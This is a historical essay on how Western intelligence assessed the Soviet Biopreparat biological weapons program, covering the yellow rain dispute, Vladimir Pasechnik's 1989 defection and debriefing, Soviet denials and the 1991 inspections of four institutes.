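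### Was ambiguity the main cause?

For her Stanford University honors thesis, *Under the Microscope*, Katarzyna Zabrocka (2013) read declassified American intelligence documents both for trends over time and for their details. She repeatedly found general statements, uncertainty about whether a Soviet program existed, and attention that came and went. She concluded that the main underlying cause was the dual-use problem, meaning the difficulty of telling legitimate research from offensive work, or a natural outbreak from an illicit one.

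Zabrocka argued that the uncertainty caused both the low priority given to biological weapons and the complacency of analysts, who expected Soviet leaders to think like American ones. She thought officials lost interest because the evidence never became clear enough to hold their attention. She recommended that intelligence agencies build stronger ties with scientists, who would be better able to judge what a line of research was for.

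Zabrocka's method is suited to showing what analysts believed. It is weaker at showing why, because an analyst with no informant and no time would write much the same vague estimate as one studying an ambiguous target. The documents were also censored, and censors tend to remove passages about sources, which would help most in telling poor collection from a hard target. The version of the 1985 memorandum now available was released only in January 2015, after Zabrocka had finished. It contains plenty of hedging, but the agencies described the arrangement of institutes and convertible plants more specifically than her summary suggests.

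Pasechnik's defection also fits poorly with her ranking. The plants were as dual-use in November 1989 as in September, but British analysts had become much more certain because Pasechnik could tell them what the work was for. Ambiguity partly explains why photographs and journals could not settle that question. Whether it stayed open for fifteen years also depended on how hard the agencies tried to find an insider and whether one could get out.

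### How many people were looking?

Very few American and British officials worked on Soviet biological weapons. Hoffman writes that they were mainly technical specialists and felt like "a lonely band" beside the vast staffs that studied nuclear weapons and the Soviet economy. The CIA even had a full-time analyst monitoring the canned goods in Soviet stores.

Lexow and Hoptman's 1965 article gives some reason to doubt that more money would have found Biopreparat. They begin by admitting that a "considerable expenditure of time and resources" had produced little. American intelligence had asked expert travelers to watch for signs of a Soviet program and had taken its evidence to the best-informed people in the United States, but neither step brought any new insight.

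Lexow and Hoptman end the article by discussing "retrenchment" and how to make the best of few resources. The shortage was partly a result of the earlier lack of findings, because a search that finds nothing is easy to cut, and after the cut it is even less likely to find anything. This supports Zabrocka's view that uncertainty led to low priority, but low priority also prolonged the uncertainty. People inside the government knew about the gap, since President Nixon's advisers agreed in 1969 that the country needed better intelligence on foreign programs.

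A larger staff might have noticed the roadblocks in satellite images of Sverdlovsk before émigrés told analysts where to look. But it would have had to search the whole Soviet Union, and a civilian plant on an ordinary working day would have had no roadblocks.

The shortage of specialists helps explain why suspicion grew so slowly and why the specialists made so little impression on their colleagues. They had few allies in a bureaucracy focused mainly on missiles.

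### Who could both know and tell?

According to Davis, Pasechnik was the first good senior source. Davis told Hoffman that before 1989 there had been no notable defections from the program and no high-level informants inside it.

Soviet security deliberately left almost no one able to describe Biopreparat as a whole to a foreign government. Doing so required both permission to travel and the wide access that Smithson found only among top staff, so the system depended on the loyalty of the few people who had both.

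Compartmentation is the best explanation for why the West missed the scale of the program. Photographs of forty plants do not show that the same military office pays for them all, and very few people were allowed to know that it did.

Less senior witnesses could also have been useful. Smithson writes that newly hired scientists noticed the unusual security at nearby buildings and soon suspected that their research would go into weapons. A dozen such people, questioned separately, might have given a patient analyst a decent outline of the program. Lexow and Hoptman mention earlier minor sources, postwar defectors who had named several people and places. Someone may have been talking in the 1980s as well. The 1985 memorandum uses the word "reportedly" where it describes the classified institutes, which suggests that the agencies had learned of the plan from a person or an intercepted message.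 The censors' deletions make it impossible to say which.

Compartmentation therefore explains why analysts could not prove the size of the network, and it probably delayed their suspicions about the civilian part. It contributed much less to their failure to persuade officials, except that it left them relying on inference, and officials more readily believe a witness.

### Would a nuclear power want such weapons?

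Doug MacEachin, who became the CIA's arms control director in March 1989, had doubted that the Soviets would bother with biological weapons. He told Hoffman he thought the weapons would have little use on the battlefield, and that nobody would go to so much trouble over them in the nuclear age.

Analysts call this kind of reasoning mirror imaging, which means assuming that a rival will judge a question as one's own side would. Davis encountered a popular argument of this kind, that the Americans had given up biological weapons because they did not work, so the Russians would not develop them. He told Frontline that this was a myth, and that the American program had been highly successful and Nixon had closed it at its peak for political reasons and to set an example for other countries. Davis also complained that people tended to stop paying attention once a treaty seemed to have solved the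 problem.

In the 1950s, the large American biological weapons program was a reason to expect a Soviet one. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the same reasoning suggested that the Soviet Union had no program at all. People who relied on this analogy could reverse their conclusion without any new evidence about the Soviet Union.

MacEachin's assumption was less foolish than it looks in hindsight, because most senior Soviet officers in the late 1960s held the same opinion. His error was to treat military value as the only reason to build the weapons. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had promoted the program largely to benefit their own fields, so an outsider could reason well about Soviet strategy and still be wrong about whether the Soviets would build them.

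There is little sign that this assumption guided the specialists themselves. The agencies had judged in 1969 that the Soviets were developing biological weapons, and after 1979 they repeatedly accused Moscow. The people who thought the weapons pointless seem mostly to have been readers of the agencies' estimates, so mirror imaging mainly explains why the estimates failed to persuade them. It may also have made the subject a lower priority in the 1970s, though nobody has produced a document in which an official turned down a request for that reason.

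### What did "yellow rain" do to the analysts' credibility?

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, announced in Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its allies in Vietnam and Laos, and of using them itself in Afghanistan. If he was right, Moscow was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers toxins as well as microbes.

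*The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) traces the charge to 1975, when refugees from Laos began describing attacks from the air. Most of them were Hmong, a mountain people whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists during the Vietnam War. About 70 percent of the reports described an oily yellow liquid that fell like rain and left sticky spots on leaves and roofs. By December 1981, reports from Laos described 260 incidents and at least 6,500 deaths. Cambodian resistance groups reported another 124 attacks and 981 deaths.

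The testimony was plentiful, but much of it was not independent. Nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two refugee camps in Thailand, both run by former officers of the defeated Hmong army. Most of the Cambodian allegations started with the forces of the deposed dictator Pol Pot, and Western analysts at first suspected propaganda. But some reports came from rival Cambodian groups, and defectors from the Vietnamese army and the Laotian government also described chemical weapons.

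Finding the poison was harder. In October 1979 a US Army medical team spent a week interviewing 31 refugees, and more than half described symptoms that fitted no known chemical weapon. The team never saw the most badly injured, who could not have survived the two-week walk to Thailand. Army chemists found no trace of known agents in the samples either. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in military medical intelligence, noticed that the symptoms resembled those caused by certain fungal toxins. Laboratories then reported such toxins on leaves with yellow spots, and Haig made his speech two months after Watson proposed the idea.

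Critics asked why an army would choose an exotic toxin when it had cheaper and deadlier chemicals. A group of academic scientists then argued that the toxins occurred naturally in the region and that the yellow rain was droppings released by swarms of honeybees in flight. Matthew Meselson, who was also the leading skeptic on Sverdlovsk, was prominent in the group. Arms Control Today judged that the scientists' work had put the administration's "smoking gun" in considerable doubt. Tucker notes that as of 2001 the United States had not withdrawn the charge about Southeast Asia, though it had apparently dropped the one about Afghanistan.

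The yellow rain dispute probably made it harder for the same agencies to be believed about biological weapons, because the two cases had become linked. Watson had drawn on classified intelligence about the Soviet biological program when she proposed the toxins. The 1985 memorandum on new Soviet agents, by the CIA and its partners, treated the use of yellow rain as already demonstrated. An official who believed the bee explanation would have read that claim about a page after the description of the convertible civilian plants, and might well have trusted both less.

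Direct evidence for this effect is scarce. Davis recalls that academics poured "a lot of cold water" on worries about Soviet compliance, but he includes Afghanistan, Southeast Asia and Sverdlovsk among those worries and does not isolate the effect of yellow rain. Meselson had reasons separate from yellow rain for doubting the American account of Sverdlovsk, such as its reliance on second-hand reports. Haig spoke in 1981, seven years after Biopreparat began work, so the controversy cannot explain why nobody had recognized the organization before then.

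### Had the specialists gone beyond their evidence?

MacEachin thought the biological weapons experts in Washington were so prone to predicting doom that they undermined their own credibility. "They went beyond the evidence too many times," he told Hoffman. He listed no cases in his published remarks, but examples are easy to find. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency was still publishing a death toll for Sverdlovsk that was several times too high, and it had attributed the release to a probable explosion. Yellow rain was a far more serious case, because the central accusation was in doubt as well as the details.

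Davis remembers the same period differently. When his interviewer suggested that the West had known nothing about the program, he answered that "we knew quite a lot of the bones," with a little flesh here and there. He said his staff lacked the detail and the "bottom line about weapons." They also could not tell whether any program was for battlefield use or for strategic attacks on an enemy's homeland.

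Davis and MacEachin were both speaking with hindsight. Davis had his staff's reputation to defend, and MacEachin had to explain why he had doubted something that turned out to be true. MacEachin had also taken over the arms control post only seven months before Pasechnik defected, so his remarks are better evidence of the mood in Washington than of any decision in the mid-1980s. The 1985 memorandum is more useful here because it was written before the defections. It supports Davis's account, since it mentions the institutes and the convertible plants. In it, the agencies also acknowledged the limits of their evidence by admitting that they could not firmly link the testing they had detected to the new agents. But they included the yellow rain claim without any such caution, which is the habit MacEachin complained about.

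MacEachin was skeptical partly because the specialists had overstated things before, so he had good reason to discount their claims. But he had also decided in advance that the weapons made no sense, and someone who thinks a program unlikely will ask for stronger proof than photographs of dual-use buildings can supply. More disciplined estimates might have earned the specialists a hearing, but they would not have revealed what was happening inside Stepnogorsk.

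Diplomacy raised the standard of proof further because, as Davis pointed out, a government has to be very sure before it openly accuses another of something on this scale. His colleagues had enough evidence to convince themselves, and American officials had enough to publish a booklet, but Soviet diplomats could explain all of it away as vaccine work. Until the autumn of 1989, neither group had a senior insider who could contradict the diplomats.

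## What did Pasechnik reveal in 1989, and why was he believed?

Vladimir Pasechnik told the British that Biopreparat was a single network of nominally civilian institutes, that it had worked on weapons continuously since the early 1970s, and that some of those weapons were meant for use against cities. He had directed one of the institutes. He defected in Paris in late October 1989, on the first trip abroad the Soviet authorities had allowed him, and specialists in England questioned him for months.

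### The director from Leningrad

Pasechnik was born in Stalingrad in October 1937 and grew up in Leningrad, now St Petersburg, where he studied physics, according to The Times' obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001). He then researched biological uses of polymers. Saxon writes in *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (2001) that Pasechnik hoped to develop new antibiotics and find treatments for incurable diseases.

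In 1974 the Ministry of Defense offered Pasechnik a laboratory of his own. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* reports that he could recruit 400 scientists and spend without limit on equipment, supposedly to do basic research that could compete with the best in the West. The laboratory became the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations (English translations of the name vary), which officially worked on vaccines and crop protection. Leitenberg, in slides for the University of Maryland (2013), lists it as one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes.

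In practice, getting staff, equipment and property took years of bureaucratic fights, according to *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), a Spectator article based on Pasechnik's first interview. The institute began work in earnest only in 1980. Pasechnik said that nobody ever told him directly what it was for. He became suspicious when military officers who specialized in biological warfare arrived, and he then learned the program's aims from top-secret documents sent to him as director.

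He also claimed he learned only after defecting that the work broke a treaty. This is possible, since *Pravda*, the party newspaper, had reported that the BWC was in force but never printed the articles that contained the ban. A British intelligence officer told Preston (1998), in *The Bioweaponeers*, that most Biopreparat scientists had never heard of the treaty. But Alibek heard about it from a KGB officer as a new recruit, and Pasechnik, as an institute director, would probably have known at least as much. He also had an obvious reason to say he found out late. This affects our view of his character more than the credibility of his description of the program.

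Pasechnik told Urban that in 1984 Biopreparat's council ordered "very intensive work with plague strains" to begin the following year. His institute was to study how to make such agents more effective weapons. Other sites handled the most dangerous microbes because the institute was in the middle of a city.

At first Pasechnik accepted the argument that the Soviet Union had to keep up with the Americans. When he stopped believing it, according to The Times, he tried to steer the institute toward medicine. The authorities refused to let him test a cancer compound his staff had developed, and used it in the weapons work instead. He then decided to sabotage the program by taking what he knew to the West. He told Urban that many of his colleagues were more cynical, and that they had well-paid jobs and saw no reason to change anything.

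### A contract in Toulouse

Saxon, who draws on a 1994 book by the journalist James Adams, writes that Pasechnik began planning his defection in 1988, but the authorities had never let him travel abroad. In the summer of 1989, when a deal with a French maker of laboratory equipment was nearly complete, Pasechnik volunteered to sign the contracts in Toulouse, and his superiors agreed in recognition of his past work. He was also general manager of a production organization called Pharmpribor, which gave him an ordinary business reason to visit France.

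Pasechnik slipped away from his KGB minder and went to the British embassy in Paris. Zilinskas writes that British intelligence verified his identity within a few hours and flew him to a safe house in England. His wife and children could join him only later.

The account that Pasechnik defected in Paris is much better supported than those that place the defection elsewhere. Urban wrote that he defected on a business trip to Britain, and the Irish Times obituary mentions a scientific conference. Saxon and Zilinskas both rely on Adams, so they aren't independent sources, but The Times also places Pasechnik at the Paris embassy and includes details that Saxon lacks, such as the minder and the second post. Urban's mistake may come from how quickly the British moved Pasechnik to England.

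### Months of questions

Christopher Davis of Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff first heard of Pasechnik from a message his boss handed him. He told Frontline that his "heart sank" because the message described a program that was at least largely strategic, not meant only for the battlefield.

Davis and colleagues "from other areas" then questioned Pasechnik over a number of months. Davis didn't name the colleagues, but accounts of the case usually include David Kelly, a government microbiologist from the Porton Down laboratory who later inspected weapons sites in Russia and Iraq. The Times also says the debriefing lasted many months, whereas Zilinskas says it lasted several years. Both could be right if officials questioned Pasechnik intensively for months and kept returning with questions afterwards. They must have recorded the essentials within about half a year, since by the following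 spring the British and American governments were sure enough to protest in Moscow.

Davis says the British told the Americans "extremely early on, as is the normal case." Leitenberg writes that American officials took part in the questioning. No exact date is public. Hoffman (2010) notes in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* that President Bush did not raise the reports when he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989. This suggests the news had reached the White House within about five weeks.

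According to Leitenberg's slides, a comment Pasechnik made when he defected led American officials to rediscover the old FBI and Army operation that had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American program. The CIA then commissioned or wrote a study of what the Soviets had believed after 1969. The people trying to understand Soviet motives had apparently forgotten, or never known, that their own government might have influenced those motives.

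### One organization behind the institutes

By 1985 American agencies had reported on secret institutes and on civilian plants that could switch to making weapons. Pasechnik described the organization that connected them. According to Urban, General V. I. Ogarkov set up the system in 1973 to continue weapons research in defiance of the treaty, and the institutes divided up the work. Obolensk, near Moscow, handled plague and anthrax, Koltsovo in Siberia worked on viruses, and the animal trials took place on Vozrozhdeniye Island, which American analysts had suspected for decades.

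Pasechnik's report that the program had continued was less surprising, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had already asserted this in public. But he also explained that the Soviet government had built part of the civilian industry for the program, which the agency had not said.

Davis later described a network of some 50 establishments with tens of thousands of workers, and this was only the civilian side. Some sites did legitimate work as a front, and others made equipment for the rest. Davis was speaking after Alibek had also defected, and after visiting some of the sites, so it is hard to tell which parts of this picture came from Pasechnik alone. Urban's figures, which are closer to Pasechnik's own account, give Biopreparat 25,000 employees and a budget of 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s. Pasechnik thought the operation was so large that many high-ranking officials must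 have known its real purpose.

### Ten times larger than what?

Many writers repeat that Pasechnik showed the program to be ten times larger than the West had thought. Sanborne writes in his 2006 article *Biopreparat* that Pasechnik told British intelligence the program was "10 times bigger than Western experts had thought," but does not explain what was ten times bigger. Sanborne lists Preston's article among his sources, but Preston gives no such figure where he describes what Pasechnik told the British. He says there that Western agencies had known of a program but not what it was developing.

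The tenfold multiple could refer to staff, sites, money or the capacity to produce weapons. If it meant staff, Western agencies would have to have estimated the civilian workforce at about 2,500, since Biopreparat had 25,000 people. The released parts of the American assessments of 1969 and 1985 contain no such figure.

The "ten times larger" claim has no known baseline. It may come from a leaked classified estimate or from a debriefer's astonished remark. Until the original source is found, the claim is a fair indication of surprise but shouldn't be used as a measurement. Later defectors couldn't have confirmed it, because they could confirm only the program's size, and the claim also depends on what Western experts had believed.

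### Weapons against cities

Davis thought the most important new claim was that the program was strategic. He told Frontline that, in the broad sense, a strategic weapon can change the outcome of a whole war. He said people also use the term more narrowly for a weapon that can strike an enemy's homeland.

Pasechnik was skeptical of the biological shells that Biopreparat worked on, because plague takes time to make people ill and an army could win or lose a battle before the infected soldiers fell sick. But he told Urban that an attack on a city of 100,000 people would kill about half of them and cause "panic on the national scale." He also said that Biopreparat's council had discussed the use of disease by special forces or terrorists in undeclared wars, where a government could deny any part in it.

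These claims rest on different kinds of knowledge. Pasechnik's post gave him access to the council's business, so he was well placed to report what it discussed. The death toll was a scientist's projection. He probably had no way to know which cities, if any, the generals had in mind.

Preston writes that the agencies learned that the United States was a "deep target", meaning one far enough away that an epidemic there would not reach the Soviet Union. But Leitenberg later found that the delivery systems the Soviet military had actually produced could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and he concluded that the targets must have been in Europe and China. He also found no apparent battlefield munition, which supports Pasechnik's view that the weapons were for something larger than battlefield use, though he leaves open whether the targets were military or civilian.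 Pasechnik was probably right that the program was strategic in Davis's broad sense, but the evidence for a planned attack on American cities is much weaker.

### What he could not see

Pasechnik knew little about the military side because compartmentation limited what even directors could learn. In 2006, Zilinskas judged that all the defectors and memoirists together had described only the ostensibly civilian part of the program. He considered the rest larger and more important, but nobody from the Ministry of Defense had yet spoken truthfully about it.

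Pasechnik's institute worked on the newest research, but Leitenberg found that in 1990 the Soviet stockpile still consisted entirely of older agents, none of them genetically modified. According to Leitenberg's slides, the military had never been enthusiastic about the new approach and partly carried on with its old methods. Someone who knew only Pasechnik's side of the program might have wrongly assumed that the stored weapons were as advanced as the experiments in Leningrad.

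Pasechnik's own account of the "super plague" was more cautious than those of three other sources. He told Urban that the attempt to develop plague resistant to antibiotics had not succeeded by the time he left. Davis told Frontline that it was very difficult to tell, but that one had to assume the Soviets either had such a strain or were close to it. Preston writes that the British concluded, after listening to Pasechnik, that the Soviet Union had already developed one. Sanborne goes further and credits the success to research under Pasechnik himself.

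### Why the specialists believed him

Pasechnik was credible largely because of his position. As head of an institute, he could give a first-hand account of almost everything in his own laboratory, and he could also report on orders and discussions at Biopreparat's council. Leitenberg's slides show how few people had comparable access. At Vector, the virus institute in Koltsovo, only 30 of 4,200 employees were cleared to know that the work was offensive.

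His account also fitted the evidence specialists already had, and he could hardly have tailored it to fit. The American memorandum of 1985 was classified, so he could not have studied it. He might conceivably have read the public booklet of 1986, but it described a military program at military sites, and repeating it would have meant telling a different story. Frank Malinoski, who took part in the later inspections, told PBS that the team expected to find something because of Sverdlovsk, other good evidence, and what Pasechnik had told them about the program.

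Some of what Pasechnik said made the program less frightening, which also supports his credibility. He doubted the battlefield shells and admitted that the work on resistant plague was unfinished. An informant who wanted to impress his hosts would have had little reason to volunteer either. However, both statements come from the 1993 interview, and he may have been less measured in the autumn of 1989.

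The West had reasons to be careful with Pasechnik's account. It knew very little about him, and according to The Irish Times his information was "at first, treated with caution." Published accounts disagree even on basic facts of his life. The Irish Times says both his parents died in the fighting at Stalingrad, while Urban says his father was killed in the war with Finland. Pasechnik had also said openly that he wanted to help stop the program, which gave him a motive to make it sound alarming. The people who questioned him were the most able to catch a technical error, but they were also the most inclined to accept his conclusion because they were already convinced that the program existed.

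A reviewer of Richard Preston's *The Demon in the Freezer* in The Independent also suggested that Pasechnik and Alibek might have elaborated on what they knew to please their new masters. Every defector has this incentive, because his welcome depends on what he can tell. But the reviewer didn't identify anything they had invented. He mainly found it puzzling that a country with so many nuclear weapons would want to use smallpox, which was much the same argument that had misled Doug MacEachin at the CIA. His doubt is more persuasive about subjects outside Pasechnik's own work. According to the book, Pasechnik told British intelligence about orders to modify smallpox, but the virus work was done at Koltsovo, and Pasechnik worked in Leningrad.

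### How his claims about the institute held up

The Soviet reaction also supports Pasechnik's account, though nobody in the West could see it at the time. Internal papers that Hoffman later obtained show that officials in Moscow realized Pasechnik could expose many of their secrets and prepared for questions.

By the end of 1992, more direct evidence had confirmed what Pasechnik said about his own institute. Russian diplomats had given the United Nations a declaration that named Leningrad as one of the sites of offensive research. When Urban visited the institute that December, its new director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, insisted that it had never been directly involved in making biological weapons, even after Urban told him that officials in Moscow had already confirmed the opposite. Another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe the director. According to Pasechnik, Sventitsky had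 himself been in charge of weapons tests at the institute. Alibek, who had held a more senior post than Pasechnik and defected that autumn, confirmed the outline of Pasechnik's story.

### When did the public learn his name?

Urban named Pasechnik in the Spectator on 23 January 1993 and stated that the British press had never named him before, though a foreign paper could have. Pasechnik also spoke to the BBC television program *Newsnight*, and within days Newsweek's *Planning a Plague* named him and quoted from the broadcast. Saxon likewise writes that the British government gave him permission to speak in early 1993. Zilinskas, citing Adams, writes that a British newspaper first identified him in 1994, which is about a year too late.

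For more than three years, only governments could assess what Pasechnik had said. Independent scientists who had argued over Sverdlovsk and yellow rain could not question him or compare his account with their own evidence.

Pasechnik spent ten years at a British government center for applied microbiology in Wiltshire, then founded a company to develop treatments for tuberculosis and other diseases. In the last weeks of his life he offered the government his research on anthrax, because of the threat of bioterrorism. He died on 21 November 2001, aged 64. Davis, his former debriefer, told the New York Times that the cause was a stroke.

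## What happened when Britain and the United States acted on his account?

Britain and the United States protested privately to Moscow in May 1990, and in January 1991 their specialists visited four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik had known well. The visits supported his account without proving it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program, and Russia agreed to further visits. The process ended in 1996, before any British or American inspector entered a Russian military biological site.

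The Soviet side of this story is unusually well documented because Vitaly Katayev, the party official whose notes recorded Kalinin's plans for receiving inspectors, kept more than 10,000 pages of internal documents on the arms race. Hoffman later obtained thousands of them, including several on how to answer questions about biological weapons.

### The argument in Moscow

Soviet officials were already arguing about what to admit before anyone protested. In a draft memorandum of 19 December 1989, an official recorded a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, but also hinted that the military compound might have been involved.

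On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry, under Eduard Shevardnadze, sent 15 people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and that an exchange would contradict earlier Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. By that reasoning, each denial made it harder to tell the truth later.

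Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, backed down the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording." Two Central Committee staff members still complained that he had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. One of them was Katayev, who helped enforce the cover-up and is also the source of the best documents on it.

### The protest of May 1990

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint formal protest. They told Shevardnadze's first deputy, Alexander Bessmertnykh, that their governments had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons program. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, and Christopher Davis told Frontline that the two leaders had authorized it by April. May is the safest date because Bessmertnykh took detailed notes at the meeting. Davis could also be right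 if the ambassadors waited some weeks after the approval.

The next day, at Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, wrote to him and Shevardnadze about the program. Hoffman describes the letter as a very selective history and takes it as evidence that Soviet officials lied to foreigners, to one another, and even to their own president.

Two days later, Shevardnadze took James Baker, the American secretary of state, to see a monastery outside Moscow. In the limousine, with only two interpreters present, Baker raised the subject and handed over a short paper on what the United States knew. Baker recalled Shevardnadze saying that "he didn't think it could be so," but that he would check. Shevardnadze's own ministry had already fought over the question in January, and Zaikov had just written to him about it.

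Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper in July. Officials met twice in Zaikov's office at the end of that month to write the reply, which Shevardnadze was to deliver near Lake Baikal on 1 August. Both the draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), and his final talking points, headed *Biological weapons*, include the sentence "We have no biological weapons" and the claim that the political leadership had looked into the matter. The final version adds that "special decisions" had followed, with instructions to the authorities to ensure strict compliance with the treaty.

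One could argue that the sentence about weapons was partly true. According to Leitenberg, the Politburo had been discussing since November 1986 whether to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the program, and destruction apparently began in late 1989. But he also describes stockpiles that still existed in 1990. Shevardnadze was also to say that no activity in the Soviet Union breached the treaty, which was false whatever had happened to the stockpiles. He later alluded to the episode in his memoirs as "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here."

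In the same talking points, the Soviet government offered to let Americans visit any biological facility named in Baker's memo, and to let American scientists work at those facilities that same year. The offer risked exposing what the government was hiding, but Kalinin had been planning for inspectors since the previous summer, and nearly all the equipment had a civilian explanation. The offer also covered only sites the Americans had named, so inspectors could see only places that Western intelligence already knew about. What Western intelligence knew about Biopreparat depended heavily on Pasechnik.

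### What did Gorbachev know?

Gorbachev had received Zaikov's letter more than two weeks before President Bush raised the subject with him at Camp David on 2 June 1990. Margaret Thatcher brought it up six days later. According to Hoffman, Gorbachev told her, "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction." When Baker spoke to him in March 1991 of a colossal program, he answered, "Maybe all this is fantasy?" Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 when British and American leaders or senior officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze about it.

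Leitenberg told Congress that Politburo documents show "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about the illegal program. Hoffman, who is more careful, finds Gorbachev's role unclear before 15 May 1990 and thinks Zaikov's letter shows that Gorbachev learned some details on that date. The letter is good evidence of what Gorbachev's subordinates told him, but poor evidence that he understood the whole program, since Zaikov presented the facts misleadingly.

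Smithson dates Gorbachev's knowledge much earlier. She writes that he approved a billion-dollar five-year plan for the program in the winter of 1987, citing Alibek's memoir and a 1999 work by Tucker. If this is right, Gorbachev knew the program's purpose about two years before Pasechnik defected. But Alibek worked far below the Politburo, and a signed copy of the plan would be much better evidence than his recollection. Either way, Gorbachev could not honestly deny all knowledge of the program after 15 May 1990, whatever Zaikov had left out.

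Why he kept denying it is harder to say. Hoffman lists possible explanations without choosing among them:

- Officials told him that the United States still had a program of its own.
- The military promised to shut the work down and did not.
- He was losing power after 1989 and did not want to confront a strong weapons establishment.
- He cared more about nuclear arms.
- He or the generals wanted to keep something in reserve.

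Leitenberg adds that the military habitually lied to Gorbachev, and that in the same months he faced food shortages, the collapse of the Warsaw Pact and Yeltsin's bid for power. All this helps explain why he did not force the generals to stop. It explains the denials less well, unless he feared that an admission would force him to confront the generals at once. *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) credits him with trying to end the program, though London and Washington never got clear evidence that he had succeeded.

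### Who chose the four sites?

David Kelly, a British microbiologist who went on all of the inspections, wrote the fullest published account of them. In Kelly (2002), *The Trilateral Agreement*, he recalls that Gorbachev at first issued the invitation without reservations and asked for nothing in return. Diplomats then spent months negotiating the length of each visit, the size of the team, the boundaries of each site, and even which vaccinations the visitors needed. They also settled which institutes the team would see, giving the hosts plenty of time to clean up and rehearse their cover stories.

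The team visited four institutes in January 1991, chosen because Pasechnik had known them well and recent, detailed information about them was available. They were his own institute in Leningrad, an immunology institute at Chekhov, the microbiology institute at Obolensk and the virus institute at Koltsovo. The two governments could send no more than 15 people, including interpreters and support staff. Kelly believed the team was the first to carry out biological weapons inspections, though he noted an earlier European arrangement in West Germany that might technically count.

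Davis, who was also on the team, described the trip to Frontline. The inspectors had two weeks for sites as far apart as Leningrad and Siberia. The hosts used much of the time for long speeches, allowed no video, and took any photographs themselves. At the immunology institute, the men in the guard room wore civilian clothes, but there were weapons on the wall. Some of the Soviet staff had never met a Westerner, and Davis thought they feared that the team's findings might implicate them personally under international law.

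### Obolensk and Koltsovo

At Obolensk the hosts kept the team out of some test chambers and the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules that Kelly considered spurious. The inspectors got into one large steel chamber, but it was dark, and the hosts said the bulb was missing or the switch broken. A colleague passed Davis a pocket torch. A Soviet official seized it and would not let go, apparently because he took it for a secret sampling device. He released it only after several minutes and an appeal to the Soviet president's authority.

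Davis then saw that the door's inner steel was heavily dented. He thought the dents came from explosive weapons tests. The hosts said the door had fitted badly and workmen had hammered it. Somebody had tidied the chamber before the visit, but removing dents from steel is harder than removing papers or cultures.

The worst clash at Koltsovo was over smallpox. An arrangement with the World Health Organization allowed the Soviet Union to keep live smallpox virus in Moscow, but Koltsovo is in Siberia. Kelly writes that technical staff admitted to doing smallpox research there and that senior officials then contradicted them. Davis remembers flat denials, then a wait of an hour or more while the hosts telephoned around the site for instructions. The two accounts differ on how much the staff admitted, but in both, the hosts had no agreed answer ready.

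Unlike the dented door, the presence of smallpox virus at Koltsovo was a breach of trust whatever the staff were doing with it, because the virus was not supposed to be there at all. But it did not prove that they were making a weapon. The hosts cited worries about smallpox surviving in bodies frozen in the permafrost, an explanation Davis found unconvincing.

In Leningrad, the institute's new management said that its test chambers were for agricultural projects and that certain machines were for grinding salt. The team could compare these answers with the account of Pasechnik, who had run the institute until fifteen months earlier.

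Pasechnik's testimony was mainly useful for checking what the hosts showed and told the inspectors. Without it, the inspectors would have had only a few hours in spotless laboratories and plausible explanations to go on. With it, Davis and his colleagues knew which buildings to ask for and which answers to challenge, and he recalls that the hosts were aware of this. Kelly similarly writes in his list of lessons that, without an honest declaration, inspectors had to use intelligence as the baseline for judging what officials told them.

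This reasoning is partly circular, because the inspectors judged the explanations partly by Pasechnik's account, and the visits then counted as confirmation of it. But some of the evidence did not depend on him. Anyone could see the dents, and the contradictions at Koltsovo came from the staff. Kelly concluded that the inspections had confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites they covered and gave good reason to trust him about the others.

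### Why was this not proof?

Under the BWC, a state may use a test chamber to try out masks or detectors. The hosts had prepared for this, and according to Davis, when they could not pass something off as civilian, they called it defensive. Lying about a door suggests that someone has something to hide, but a government may also want to hide defensive work.

Documents or samples might have settled some of these questions, but Kelly says the team found it impossible to deal with documents and the two sides argued over sampling. He concludes that the inspections confirmed what American and British intelligence had believed but did not produce "the proverbial 'smoking gun'".

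The same problem arose in December 1991, when a Soviet team that included Alibek visited four American sites while a few British officials observed. Three were military sites that had been part of the American program before 1969, and the fourth belonged to a contractor that supplied vaccines to the armed forces. The visitors saw dilapidated bunkers, derelict filling lines and, at Dugway in Utah, test grids that still worked. They claimed that the United States had mothballed its program and could revive it. Kelly thought this was an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations, and he notes that the Americans had used the Dugway grids for defensive work during the Gulf War.

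He was surely right, since the Americans had publicly ended their program and destroyed their stocks. But someone who knew only what the two teams had seen could have made a case against either country. Telling the two apart required knowing the history and purpose of each site, and much of that knowledge about the Soviet sites came from Pasechnik.

### Yeltsin's admission

The Soviet Union dissolved in the same month as the visit to America. Yeltsin, now leading an independent Russia, had no personal stake in Gorbachev's denials. Leitenberg says the United States forced Yeltsin to admit publicly in 1992 that the offensive program had existed and had continued until that March. In April Yeltsin banned the work by decree. According to Urban, Russian diplomats later claimed in a declaration to the United Nations that everything had stopped on the day of the decree.

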